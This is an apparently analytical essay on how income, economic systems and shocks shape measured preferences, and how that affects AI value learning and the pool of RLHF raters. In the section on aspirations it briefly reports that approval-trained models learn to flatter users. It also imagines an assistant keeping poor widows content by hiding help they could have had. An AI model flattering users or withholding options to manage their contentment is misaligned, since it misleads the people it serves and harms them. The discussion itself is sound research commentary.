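Two features of a society accounted for a substantial part of the differences. People made more generous offers where cooperation brought greater benefits in everyday life, which helps explain the whale hunters' offers, since catching a whale takes a group. They also made more generous offers where they were more involved in markets, the opposite of what one would expect if markets made people selfish. The experiments therefore support the general claim that economic life shapes behaviour, but count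 against Smart and colleagues' account of how it does so.

It is less clear that ultimatum offers reveal what people value. A student who cares only about money still has good reason to be generous. An offer of 20 out of 100 is accepted half the time, so he keeps 40 on average, whereas he keeps 55 if he offers 45 and his partner is sure to accept. The dictator game removes this motive because the second player cannot refuse, and students' average offers fall to between 20% and 30%. Ultimatum offers could therefore differ between two societies because people care about others to different degrees or because they expect different offers to be rejected.

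The association with markets also rests on only 15 societies, and people who trade more may differ in other ways, such as how often they deal with strangers. Within societies, Henrich and colleagues found that individual economic circumstances did not consistently predict how people played. If trading changed tastes individually, the villagers who traded most should have made the highest offers.

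Shared custom seems a better explanation. Henrich and colleagues found that people often played the game much as they dealt with each other in daily life, and the usual explanation for the rejections in New Guinea is that accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt. A player who follows such a custom may also care about it and give it as her reason, much as Erna would with her manners. But a system that had learned her choices in the game would have learned a local rule for dividing money, and it would need to know much more to predict what she would do with a neighbour's canoe.

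### One country under two economic systems

Comparing a Machiguenga village with an Indonesian one can't separate the effects of economic life from those of language, religion, ecology and other differences. Germany allows a closer comparison because it was one country until 1945, then had a communist east and a capitalist west, and reunited in 1990.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. Some of this could be self-interest, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for economic incentives. It was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, and the researchers calculated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

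That may have been optimistic. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, in *Good bye Lenin revisited*, found that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed significantly. Evidence from people born after reunification suggested that parents had passed on their preferences. A record of these people's choices would therefore partly reflect a communist economy that had disappeared before they were born.

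The comparison depends on the two populations having been alike before the division, and they were not entirely alike. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) showed that the areas that became East and West Germany already differed in many social and economic statistics before the Second World War. About a fifth of the East's population also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave, migration would account for some of the difference in attitudes. This weakens the case for attributing the whole gap to communism, though it would be surprising if forty years of it had contributed nothing.

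Even if communism caused the entire gap, people may not differ in what they ultimately care about. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the 2005 research, mentions indoctrination as one possible mechanism, such as schools that taught the virtues of communism. A pupil might have learned to value equality for its own sake. She might also have learned that the state is the best provider of a secure old age, which West Germans want too. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, learning to value equality would change her ends, while learning to rely on the state would change only her beliefs about the means. Questions about what the government should do cannot easily distinguish these changes.

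### Growing up in a recession

Researchers have also looked for effects of economic events within one system. The best-known study, *Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2009), no longer holds up. It argued that experiencing a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 permanently changes what people want from government.

Giuliano and Spilimbergo studied the effect of recessions by comparing Americans of similar ages whose regions had fared differently when they were young. Comparing generations would not have isolated this effect, because people born in the same year also share wars, music and schooling. Respondents answered survey questions about whether the government should help the poor, whether it spent enough on them, and whether people get ahead through hard work or luck. Giuliano and Spilimbergo reported that those who had lived through a recession when young favoured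 redistribution more, put more weight on luck, and tended to vote for left-wing parties.

The Review of Economic Studies published the article in 2014 and retracted it in January 2023. Its notice, *Retraction of: Growing up in a Recession*, states that nobody could replicate the original findings, probably because of an accidental coding error. The original code and data no longer exist, and a new analysis of very similar data did not support the results.

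A separate replication published the same year, *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession* (Bietenbeck and Thiemann, 2023), was more favourable to the original findings. It reproduced the results from the two main surveys for questions that directly measure support for redistribution, and found similar results after adding recent years and in a third international survey. Its results for other outcomes were less clear. The retraction notice does not distinguish between outcomes, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. An effect on support for redistribution remains plausible, but the broader claim about a lasting change of outlook has lost most of its evidence.

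*Recession experiences during early adulthood shape prosocial attitudes later in life* (Bietenbeck, Sunde and Thiemann, 2025) uses survey answers from about 64,000 people in 74 countries. People who had experienced a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were less prosocial later, meaning less inclined to help or trust others. This association appeared mainly among men, and the study found no such effect for recessions at other ages.

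So the same experience may make people more supportive of redistribution but less generous. Both can be true if people who have seen jobs vanish want the state to insure them. An observer would then be wrong to infer kindness from their support for welfare spending, or to infer selfishness from their reluctance to give and expect them to vote against that spending.

### What seems to stay the same

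Some patterns appear almost everywhere researchers have looked. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later, in local currency. They tested for five known inconsistencies in such choices. One is that people are more impatient about small sums than large ones. For example, someone might take £10 today over £11 next year, but wait a year for £1,100 instead of taking £1,000 today.

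The inconsistencies appeared reliably across the sample, and people on lower incomes did not differ significantly from others. Anyone building known human biases into a model of the chooser may therefore be able to use the same list in many countries. However, choice patterns did vary with inequality and with a country's wider financial circumstances. Some of that variation is probably rational. If prices rise by 50% in a year, £100 paid next year buys only what £67 buys today, so a person who takes the money now need not be impatient. An analyst who ignored inflation would get that person's discount rate wrong, which is one of the errors that Skalse and Abate found can do the most damage.

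All 61 countries use money and have prices, so comparing them cannot show that the patterns hold outside market economies. It also cannot separate the effect of having little money from other differences between rich and poor countries. Experiments that change people's finances within one country are better suited to isolating that effect.

Values themselves may also be stable. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that all cultures share a fixed set of basic values, and that adults tend to keep theirs over time. Smart and colleagues reject his theory, citing ethnographic work that finds values more varied and more dependent on the situation. If Schwartz is right, societies differ in how much weight they give to the same basic values, and a method that learned each society's weights might infer its members' values fairly well.

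### The economists' defence

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They explained apparent changes in taste by changes in prices, incomes and what people have learned. In their best-known example, someone who listens to a lot of classical music gets better at appreciating it, so each further hour gives her more enjoyment. She then listens more, but her underlying taste for enjoyment hasn't changed.

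The German findings fit this theory quite well. East and West Germans could want security equally, but East Germans had spent decades learning to live with a state that arranged jobs and pensions, while West Germans had learned to arrange more for themselves. The theory may also explain why the gap was larger among older people, who had more to unlearn and fewer years to benefit from learning something new.

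My difficulty with this defence is that it is almost too successful.

 

Economists can attribute any change in behaviour to something people learned, unless they must say in advance what was learned and then measure it. Even if Stigler and Becker's theory is true, it does not help a system that learns from choices. The tastes they treat as stable are for things like enjoyment and security, while the data record choices of concerts, pension plans and chatbot answers. People's rankings of these options would still change with place and period, and a developer would need to know people's circumstances to infer the underlying tastes.

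The defence is stronger on selfishness, since a reward function can include a concern for other people. Ernst Fehr, one of the experimenters in the 15 societies, and Klaus Schmidt had proposed a formula of this kind in 1999:

Utility = own share − α × (amount behind the other player) − β × (amount ahead of the other player)

Here α measures how much a person minds having less than the other player, and β how much she minds having more. Suppose she is offered 20 out of 100. Accepting would leave her 60 behind the other player and has a utility of 20 − 60α. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and has a utility of 0. She will therefore reject the offer if α is above one third, which is an ordinary level of dislike for unfairness.

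The formula fits behaviour in New Guinea less well. Someone offered 70 out of 100 would be 40 ahead, so she would reject the offer only if 70 − 40β were below zero, which requires β to be above 1.75. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1, because anyone with a higher value would throw money away to reduce her lead. Adding a penalty for being in someone's debt fixes the formula, which shows that a reward function can represent the custom, but researchers needed to know about the custom before they could add the penalty.

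A reward model is a neural network, so it can learn a concern about debt from raters' choices without anyone writing out its terms. But if no rater comes from a place where gifts create debts, the ratings will not reflect that concern, and the model cannot learn it from them, however flexible it is.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Philosophers have been less sure than Stigler and Becker that adjustment to circumstances is harmless. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants them, so by his present preferences he has lost nothing. Elster thought that such a preference should count for less, because the fox neither chose nor noticed the process that produced it.

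He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a monk might, and from learning. Someone who moves to the country because she has to and comes to love it may have learned something about herself. But if she loses interest in it as soon as she can afford the city again, her earlier liking looks more like the fox's dislike of the grapes. The two can be told apart only when circumstances change, and most records of choices come from people whose circumstances have stayed much the same.

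Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty, citing a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were healthier, given how badly women in their position fared. They had apparently come to regard poor health as normal. What people say about their wants or their wellbeing can therefore adapt too, so asking them may not correct for the limits of choice data.

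Gabriel's concern about AI applies here, because an assistant that learned from the widows would offer them little medical help, and they would be content with it. It could also keep them content by never showing them the help they could have had.

It is hard to decide which preferences have adapted. East Germans may have wanted a large state because they had grown used to one, but West Germans had grown used to a smaller one. Elster's comparison gives a mixed result, since East Germans' views have shifted since 1990 but not changed fully. Calling one side's preferences distorted and the other's genuine requires adding to the survey answers a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

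### Following aspirations instead

If preferences adapt to bad circumstances, one response is to stop aligning AI systems with them, as Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. Like Smart and colleagues, they reject preferences as a stand-in for values, but they don't want AI to represent the values of a wider range of cultures either. They think many widely held values are harmful and that a system that reproduced them faithfully would help preserve them.

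They would train AI systems to be competent, judged by whether their advice works rather than whether users like it. Systems would have to pursue that aim within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond these four requirements, which they call a floor, systems could adapt to local conventions and real disagreements about values, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

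Their strongest argument is that people often say they want one thing from an AI and reward another. Users say they value honesty, but raters tend to reward agreement, so models trained for approval learn to flatter. Flattery affects outcomes less than it affects ratings. For example, a business plan can fail even if the founder enjoyed reading it.

The evidence about harmful values is less convincing. Kazeev and Phan report that roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. But saying that a practice is common doesn't imply approval, and may be a complaint. Kazeev and Phan describe such behaviour as a rational adaptation to bad institutions. Someone who uses a cousin's influence to get a job may well prefer a country where she didn't have to, so her behaviour may reflect limited options as much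 as bad values.

Other examples do concern what people believe to be right. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. These adults have stated their view, so one cannot dismiss it as a habit that conflicts with what they say they want. To exclude it, someone has to decide that it is not among humanity's aspirations.

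Kazeev and Phan answer that the floor does not depend on anyone's taste, because each part has an external test. The accuracy of a claim can be checked against reality, the competence of advice against its results, and a system's honesty against its own internal probabilities. Rules can be checked for whether they apply predictably to everyone. They concede that relying on external tests is itself a choice made within a tradition. The tests also cannot determine how to weigh telling a painful truth against staying silent out of kindness, or which results a person should care about, although Kazeev and Phan leave the latter largely to the user.

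The floor also doesn't clearly exclude everything they want it to. They count more than 130 jurisdictions where physical punishment at home is lawful and 67 countries where consensual same-sex activity is a crime. A ban on same-sex relationships that courts applied predictably to everyone would pass their test for the rule of law. An accurate system could report that hitting children harms their development, but that counts against the practice only for someone who already gives the harm enough weight. In practice, a further commitment to equality and protection from violence seems to rule these views out. Many people would share that commitment, but it is not one of the four requirements.

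Kazeev and Phan say that no new institution is needed to make these decisions, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. They would publish each version with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They also note that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that training on preferences is hardly democratic when the raters are whoever a company could afford to hire. Both points are fair, but their proposal leaves the first draft of humanity's aspirations to the people who write the tests, who also grew up in a particular period and kind of economy.

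## Experiments on how income changes measured preferences

Richer people tend to make more patient choices about money. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* (Haushofer and Fehr, 2019) cites a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries that found this pattern both between and within countries. Poverty might make people care less about the future, or people who care less about the future might end up poor. People who are short of cash might also take money early because they need it, even if they care about next year as much as anyone else. A system that learned from these choices would record impatience in every case. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to observe people whose income changes while the rest of their lives stays much the same.

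### Willingness to pay

The same difficulty arises with an ordinary purchase. A person's willingness to pay for something is the highest price at which she would still buy it. Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2026), in *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, derive it from how much she wants the thing and how much she would miss the money. In their model she buys at price p if

t + u(y − p) ≥ u(y)

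Here y is her income, t is the strength of her want, and u gives the worth to her of the money she has left for everything else. Economists often take u to be the logarithm, which implies that an extra pound matters half as much to someone with twice the income. The most she will pay is then

y × (1 − exp(−t))

| Income | Strength of want (t) | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 975 |
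| 20,000 | 0.10 | 1,903 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 4,877 |

The woman in the second row wants the item twice as much as the richer woman in the third row, but would pay less than half as much for it. To offer the same price, she would have to want it about 5.6 times as much as the richer woman does.

How far income distorts the figures depends on the shape of u. If an extra pound were worth the same to everyone, which few economists believe, the most a person would pay would equal t, whatever her income. The prices people pay aren't enough to determine the shape of u, so an analyst has to assume it or get it from another source.

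The distortion matters whenever someone uses money to compare different people's wants or adds up their willingness to pay. A system that gave the last hotel room to whoever would pay most for it would favour the rich, even if its designers believed they were giving it to the person who wanted it most. Augias and colleagues find a similar problem in the pricing of goods, where dividing a market to maximise buyers' total gains, measured in money, can benefit wealthy buyers at the expense of poorer ones.

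One person's prices still rank her wants correctly as long as her income stays the same. The woman on 20,000 would pay 1,903 for the thing she wants more and 975 for the thing she wants less. If she gets a much better job halfway through her record, the record becomes misleading, because she might then pay 4,877 for something she wants only half as much as the thing she would once have paid 1,903 for.

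This arithmetic would apply if a developer used the subscriptions users keep or the upgrades they buy to infer what they value. It does not apply to ratings, which involve no payment.

An analyst who knows people's incomes can try to allow for them, but the result depends on how income enters the model. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) compares ways of doing this in models of travel choices, where people trade money against journey time and changes of train. One way is to let income alter how much people mind the cost. If sensitivity to cost falls with the square root of income, for example, someone who earns four times the average minds each pound half as much and will pay twice as much to save an hour. Another way is to let income multiply the sensitivities to time, changes and cost by the same factor. That factor cancels out of every willingness to pay, so the model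 cannot represent any effect of income on it.

This mistake is easy to make with Boltzmann rationality, because its parameter β multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor. Letting β vary between rich and poor users only allows one group to choose more consistently than the other, though a developer might think it accounts for income.

Some differences between rich and poor buyers come from their tastes rather than their incomes. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* (2025) separates the differences that higher income causes from those that arise because people with different tastes end up on different incomes. Someone who cares little for expensive holidays may have less reason to take a demanding, well-paid job, and might still not book such a holiday if she got a pay rise. Willingness to pay can also be low at any income, as *New Compensating and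 Equivalent Variation Closed-form Solutions for Non-Separable Public Goods* (2024) shows for things like public works, so a low figure doesn't by itself show that someone is poor.

### Impatience and shortage of cash

Most experiments on income concern patience. Researchers usually offer a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and calculate a discount rate from the point at which people switch from one to the other. Dean and Sautmann (2021), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, argue that such choices may not reveal how patient people are.

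They give an example of someone who lives for two periods. Suppose she earns 3,000 francs both this week and next, can borrow without interest, and gets logarithmic utility from what she spends. If she cares equally about both weeks, she spends 3,000 in each. If she cares half as much about next week, she borrows and spends 4,000 now and 2,000 later. An experimenter then offers her 300 francs today or slightly more in a week. Both versions of her wait, so the experiment doesn't detect the difference in patience that shows in their spending. The impatient one waits because she has already moved so much spending into this week that an extra franc now is worth no more to her than an extra franc later.

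Now suppose she cannot borrow. Economists call this a liquidity constraint, meaning that she is unable to spend now because she lacks both cash and credit. The impatient version has to spend 3,000 in each week and will wait only if the later sum is at least double. But a perfectly patient woman who earns 1,500 this week and 3,000 next week would also want double, because a franc is worth twice as much to her in the lean week:

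| How she values next week | Earnings this week and next | Can she borrow? | Later sum needed to make her wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as this week | 3,000 and 3,000 | Yes | Any larger sum |
| Half as much | 3,000 and 3,000 | Yes | Any larger sum |
| Half as much | 3,000 and 3,000 | No | Double |
| As much as this week | 1,500 and 3,000 | No | Double |

Here the woman can take either payment, unlike in the noodles example, where the restaurant was out of reach on most nights. An analyst who recorded her options perfectly would still misjudge her patience.

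The argument assumes that people think about the rest of their finances when they answer. Many experimenters have instead assumed that people treat the choice in isolation. If so, a household's answers should not change when it has a bad week. Dean and Sautmann tested this with 1,013 households in Mali. They offered a choice between 50 to 400 francs today and 300 francs (about $0.60 at market exchange rates) in a week, and collected three consecutive weeks of data on each household's finances.

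Households chose more patiently when they had more savings or unexpected income, and less patiently when something went wrong that cost them money. They were also less patient in weeks when they spent more, mainly because of emergencies, food and other necessities. Dean and Sautmann conclude that these households could borrow and save to some extent, but on terms that got worse the more they needed to borrow.

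The researchers did not control which households had a bad week, so something else could have changed at the same time. But a stable trait such as patience cannot explain why the same household's answers vary with its finances from week to week. A person who switches from patient to impatient choices is not necessarily inconsistent, because her circumstances may have changed.

### Money and effort before payday

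For *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes below $40,000 for two online studies. They found out when each person was next due to be paid, then randomly chose whether to open the survey to them shortly before or after that payday.

The data on choices over time come from about 1,060 people in the first study. Those whose surveys opened before payday typically had 22% less cash and 31% less in the bank than the others, and had spent 20% less in the past week. Each person divided $500 between an earlier and a later cheque, with interest of up to 3% on the later one. The earlier cheque was set to go out either that day or four weeks later.

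This let the researchers measure present bias, which is an extra preference for immediate rewards. A present-biased person might choose £100 today over £110 next month, but wait the extra month if both payments were a year later. Making the earlier cheque immediate raised the amount people put into it by $10.60 more in the before-payday group than in the after-payday group (95% confidence interval about $3 to $18). The groups did not differ detectably in their general discount rate, so being short of money affected only choices that involved the present.

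People who are short of money have an obvious reason to want cash today, but no obvious reason to put off a survey. If money troubles weakened their self-control, however, we would expect to see the effect in choices about unpleasant work too. Carvalho and colleagues therefore also asked people to choose between a shorter survey due within 5 days and a 30-minute survey due within 35 days, and then offered the same choice with both deadlines extended by 85 days.

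Both groups were present-biased about effort. Their monthly discount rate was about 9 percentage points higher when the shorter survey was due within days. But the before-payday group was no more present-biased than the after-payday group. Its estimated present bias was 3 points lower, and the confidence interval excludes it being more than about 2 points higher. Carvalho and colleagues think liquidity constraints probably explain the result with money.

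Comparing money with effort is useful because researchers do not need to know anyone's bank balance. However, people may discount work and money at different rates, and dollars cannot be converted into minutes spent on a questionnaire, so the researchers could not test whether the two effects differed in size. They also looked at people without credit cards, who should be more financially constrained, and found a clear effect on their choices about money. The effect was half as large and not statistically significant among people with cards, but the difference between the two groups was not significant either.

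The $10.60 is also only about 2% of the $500. The true effect of being short of money was probably somewhat larger than measured, since about 30% of the people assigned to answer before payday started the survey after it. However, everyone knew that more money was coming, and Carvalho and colleagues say it is still unknown whether lasting poverty has the same effect.

Their studies also bear on whether poor people make more mistakes. Some psychologists argue that scarcity takes up people's attention and makes them choose worse. If so, a value learner would need to allow for more error when modelling people in financial trouble. In the first study, people's choices responded sensibly to a higher interest rate in 84% of comparisons after payday and about 82% before it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

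The second study repeated a test of mental control on which Indian sugarcane farmers had been about 19% slower before harvest than after it. The Americans were 0.3% faster before payday than after it, and with over 2,700 people taking the test, the study was large enough to detect an effect a tenth the size of India's. A harvest may change a family's finances far more than a payday does, but the result still gives little support for treating people's choices as less reliable in the days before payday.

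### Losing money in the laboratory

Haushofer and Fehr tested whether a loss of income changes patience even when it doesn't leave people short of cash. They recruited 148 men, average age 22, from the University of Zurich's pool of volunteers. A rich group started with 1,000 points and a poor group with 100, with 70 points worth one Swiss franc. Both groups earned more points by counting zeros in tables of digits for about half an hour. Then half of the rich group lost about 919 points each, roughly 13 francs, and half of the poor group gained the same amount.

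The design separates the effect of having little money from the effect of losing it. After the change, the men who had lost money had the same average balance as those who had been poor throughout, and differed from them only in how they had reached it.

The men then chose between 30 francs in 6 or 12 months and a smaller sum the next day. Those who had lost money would on average accept 16.43 francs the next day, compared with 19.43 francs for those who had been poor throughout (p = 0.039). Haushofer and Fehr also estimated present bias as a factor that multiplies the value of anything not available immediately. It was 0.75 after a loss and 0.89 without one (p = 0.048), which makes a promise of 30 francs worth 22.50 and 26.70 francs respectively, before ordinary discounting for the length of the wait. Men who had been poor throughout did not differ significantly from men who had been rich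 throughout.

Losing 13 francs in an afternoon is unlikely to leave a student unable to buy dinner, so a liquidity constraint is a poor explanation. The result is some evidence that losing income can affect discounting itself, but it is weak because each group contained only about 37 men and both p-values are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also measured several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one or two would pass that threshold by chance. Haushofer and Fehr found no significant difference between the effects of a loss and a gain on the estimated factor (p = 0.35).

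It is also unclear whether the men came to care less about the future. They were no keener to earn the money back, and neither their reported stress nor their levels of the stress hormone cortisol explained the result. Haushofer and Fehr suggest that a sudden loss may make the world seem riskier. A man whose balance has just halved for no stated reason may wonder whether a payment promised for next year will arrive. In that case his beliefs would have changed but his patience would not, and a learner that inferred a new discount rate would be wrong.

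### Patience after an earthquake

The payday and laboratory studies changed people's finances for days or minutes. In *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026) looked for a lasting change in patience after the April 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. They combine what people say with what they spend.

People give more impatient answers about money both when they become less patient and when they become poorer, but the two changes should affect spending differently. In the earlier two-week example, the woman who can borrow has 6,000 francs in all and spends 3,000 now if she is patient. If she becomes less patient, she spends 4,000 now. If she stays patient but loses a third of her total income, she spends 2,000 now. So when someone's answers become more impatient, her preferences have probably changed if she also spends more now, and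 she has probably become poorer if she spends less.

The Bank of Italy had asked the same households about their patience, income, wealth and spending before and after the earthquake. Molnar and colleagues focused on people in places that shook but were not damaged, because people with damaged homes would have needed cash for repairs, which would have confounded the comparison. Reconstruction money went only to damaged municipalities, so it could not explain higher spending among the people they studied.

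They compared these households first with unshaken households across Italy, and then only with unshaken ones within 125 kilometres of the epicentre. The shaking had spread unevenly through the ground, so towns at the same distance could be affected quite differently. The nearby unshaken households had seen a similar fall in income, so comparing against them better separates the experience of the earthquake from its effects on the local economy.

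People who had felt the earthquake became less patient. On a scale where 100 means not minding a wait at all, their scores fell from an average of 92 by about 5.5 points compared with the rest of Italy, and by about 6 points compared with the nearby group. People interviewed within weeks of the earthquake already gave less patient answers than those interviewed just before it.

Shaken households' spending on things other than durable goods rose by about €2,100 a year, or 11%, compared with unshaken households on the same income. Without the adjustment for income, the rise was about €1,400, or 7%. The shaken households also saved less for years afterwards. Both changes are consistent with a fall in patience.

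The whole method depends on the result for spending, which is much less secure than the result for patience. Because only a limited number of municipalities shook without damage, Molnar and colleagues also ran a check in which they repeatedly reassigned the earthquake at random among municipalities. In about 1% of these reassignments, the change in stated patience was as large as the real one. For spending, compared with the nearby group, the figure was 41%. The 11% rise in spending is therefore suggestive at most, although the standard calculation gives stronger support for it.

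A second difficulty comes from Mali. Households there were less patient in weeks with urgent expenses, when they also spent more. An urgent expense therefore produces the same signs as a loss of patience:

| What has changed | Stated patience | Spending now |
|---|---|---|
| She cares less about the future | Falls | Rises |
| She has less money | Falls | Falls or stays the same |
| She has an urgent expense | Falls | Rises |

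Molnar and colleagues excluded damaged homes, which removes the most obvious expense, and they found no sign of extra spending on home maintenance or relatives moving in. But people who felt the earthquake also reported worse health, by about as much as ten years of ageing, and illness can be expensive even in a country with public health care.

Molnar and colleagues also consider whether people became less patient because they expected to die sooner. For this to explain the whole fall in patience, a 40-year-old would have to expect 21 more years of life instead of 42. Greater uncertainty should have had the opposite effect, making people save more. The researchers think stress is the most likely cause, because patience fell most among people over 70 and those already in poor health, but they did not measure stress directly.

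The spending analysis excludes households living hand to mouth, about 28% of the sample. These households have almost no savings, so they cannot spend more however impatient they become, and their spending would be a misleading measure of impatience. The method requires this exclusion, but it removes the people whose choices are most limited by lack of money.

It is also in some tension with Dean and Sautmann's theory, in which people with easy access to savings and credit should answer according to market interest rates, whatever their patience. Molnar and colleagues need these people's answers to reflect patience at least partly. They cite studies in which people who gave less patient answers also saved less and built up less wealth, so the answers seem to carry some information about patience, though it is hard to say how much.

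Apart from the earthquake, the Italian survey contains direct evidence that income affects people's answers. Before 2009, people gave less patient answers when their income was temporarily low. Their answers followed their current income more closely than their later income, which is hard to explain if income and patience are linked only because patient people earn more.

### What carries over to value learning

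These studies did not train or test any AI system, so applying them to value learning requires an argument. That argument is strongest for systems that learn from saving, borrowing and spending. Suppose a user of an AI financial assistant takes out an expensive loan a week before payday. If the assistant infers that she cares little about next month, it may offer her more loans, whereas if it infers that she is short of cash, it might help her delay a bill. As Molnar and colleagues point out, giving people money can reverse impatience caused by a lack of money, but not a real change in patience.

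A learner that treated the impatience of cash-poor people as their true preference would also infer the wrong discount rate, the error that worried Skalse and Abate. It is unknown whether this error would do much harm in practice, and the effect that Carvalho and colleagues measured was small.

The experiments also suggest that it would help a developer to record how much money people had when they chose, or to ask the same people to trade off time as well as money. If their choices about money changed around payday but their choices about time did not, she would have reason not to change her estimate of their patience.

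These results are much weaker evidence about ratings, because rating an answer doesn't involve spending the rater's own money, so a liquidity constraint can't affect it directly. A rater's finances might still affect her view of an answer about debt or insurance, but none of these experiments tested that. They also don't show that income changes values in general. Carvalho and colleagues found no effect on willingness to take risks, and in the Zurich experiment the groups did not differ on a separate task about how people treat others.

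As with adaptive preferences, even a precise measurement of the change would not determine what a system should do. If fear after the earthquake left some Italians caring less about the future, someone would still have to decide whether the system should take their earlier patience into account.

The evidence is most limited for people who have been poor for a long time. The Americans before payday were short of money for a few days, and the men in Zurich were poor only within a game. Dean and Sautmann studied poor households, but they followed each one for only three weeks. They could see that answers changed when a household had a bad week, but could not learn what these families would have wanted after years with more money.

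## Studies of raters and of what their ratings measure

Some researchers now record raters' income, education and other characteristics alongside their scores, which makes it possible to check how much the scores depend on who gives them. Others have asked whether the scores reflect preferences at all.

### Who the raters are

OpenAI used about 40 raters for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that it tuned on ratings in 2022. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which compares several early rater pools, reports that 19 of the 40 gave demographic details, and 14 of those 19 were under 35. Twenty-eight people supplied more than 80% of the feedback for an assistant that Anthropic described in 2022.

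OpenAI chose its raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that the company treated agreement below 75% as grounds for a soft rejection. It also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. The 40 raters it chose were therefore unusual even among people willing to do this work.

Rater pools have since grown, but larger pools are not necessarily more varied. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites public reporting that large AI companies hire raters through outside vendors, which often concentrate their teams in particular regions and charge far more than they pay the workers. Some platforms have tens of thousands of workers. Public sources rarely show whether the people who compare answers also label violent or abusive material, or what a particular rater saw earlier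 in the week.

To build a broader pool of raters, the PRISM researchers recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants described themselves in a survey and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then talked to several language models and rated the models' answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100.

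For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these people two years later. They note that the original sample still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. In the UK and the US, the researchers had matched samples of 300 people to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but such samples can still be richer or poorer than the country as a whole. The researchers paid returning participants £12 an hour, a modest wage in Britain but a high one in many of the other 51 countries they lived in, so the study may have attracted people from quite different parts of the income range in different countries.

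### How far ratings vary with the rater

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recorded both income and education in *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 Prolific participants to score the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely harmless) to 100 (the greatest possible harm). A language model wrote the requests in graded versions, from innocent to plainly dangerous, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones to leave room for disagreement.

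Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower harm scores. People who used social media more, or had more experience of abuse online, gave higher scores. Income was not a significant predictor. Together, the rater traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%.

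A small share of the variation can still matter in borderline cases. If scores had a standard deviation of 35 points, for example, 2.3% of the variance would correspond to a typical difference of about 5 points between raters with different traits. That difference would rarely change the verdict on a request that most people score at 90, but it could easily do so for a request that averages 48.

The result for income is weak evidence that income doesn't matter. Older and more educated raters tended to report higher incomes, and the researchers used a method that drops predictors which add little to the others, so it could have kept education and dropped income even if income caused part of the difference. People too poor to have a reliable internet connection are also unlikely to be on Prolific.

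The result for education is less certain than 15,000 ratings would suggest, because the ratings came from only 100 people. As Li and colleagues describe it, their analysis allowed for differences between requests but not for unexplained differences between raters. It therefore treated each person's 150 ratings largely as separate pieces of evidence about the effect of education.

Harm ratings may also fail to show an effect of income, because income seems more likely to affect whether a rater finds advice useful. For example, advice to consult a solicitor is useful to a tenant who can afford one and nearly worthless to one who can't, but both might agree that it is harmless. PluriHarms contains requests without answers, so it can't be used to test this.

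PRISM-X provides indirect evidence about how much people's preferences over answers differ. Kirk and colleagues trained one model to adapt to each participant's earlier ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. When participants talked to both without knowing which was which, they liked the personalised one only marginally better. That would be surprising if their preferences differed greatly. But the original dataset averaged only about 46 ratings per person, and the researchers trained a fairly small model, so the method may have missed real differences.

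### Whether a rating expresses a preference

The comparisons so far assume that each rater has a preference and that her score reflects it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption using research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion, but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

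A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that the same treatment has a 10% mortality rate. Unlike someone with a non-attitude, they care about the outcome, but the wording affects which aspect of it they think about.

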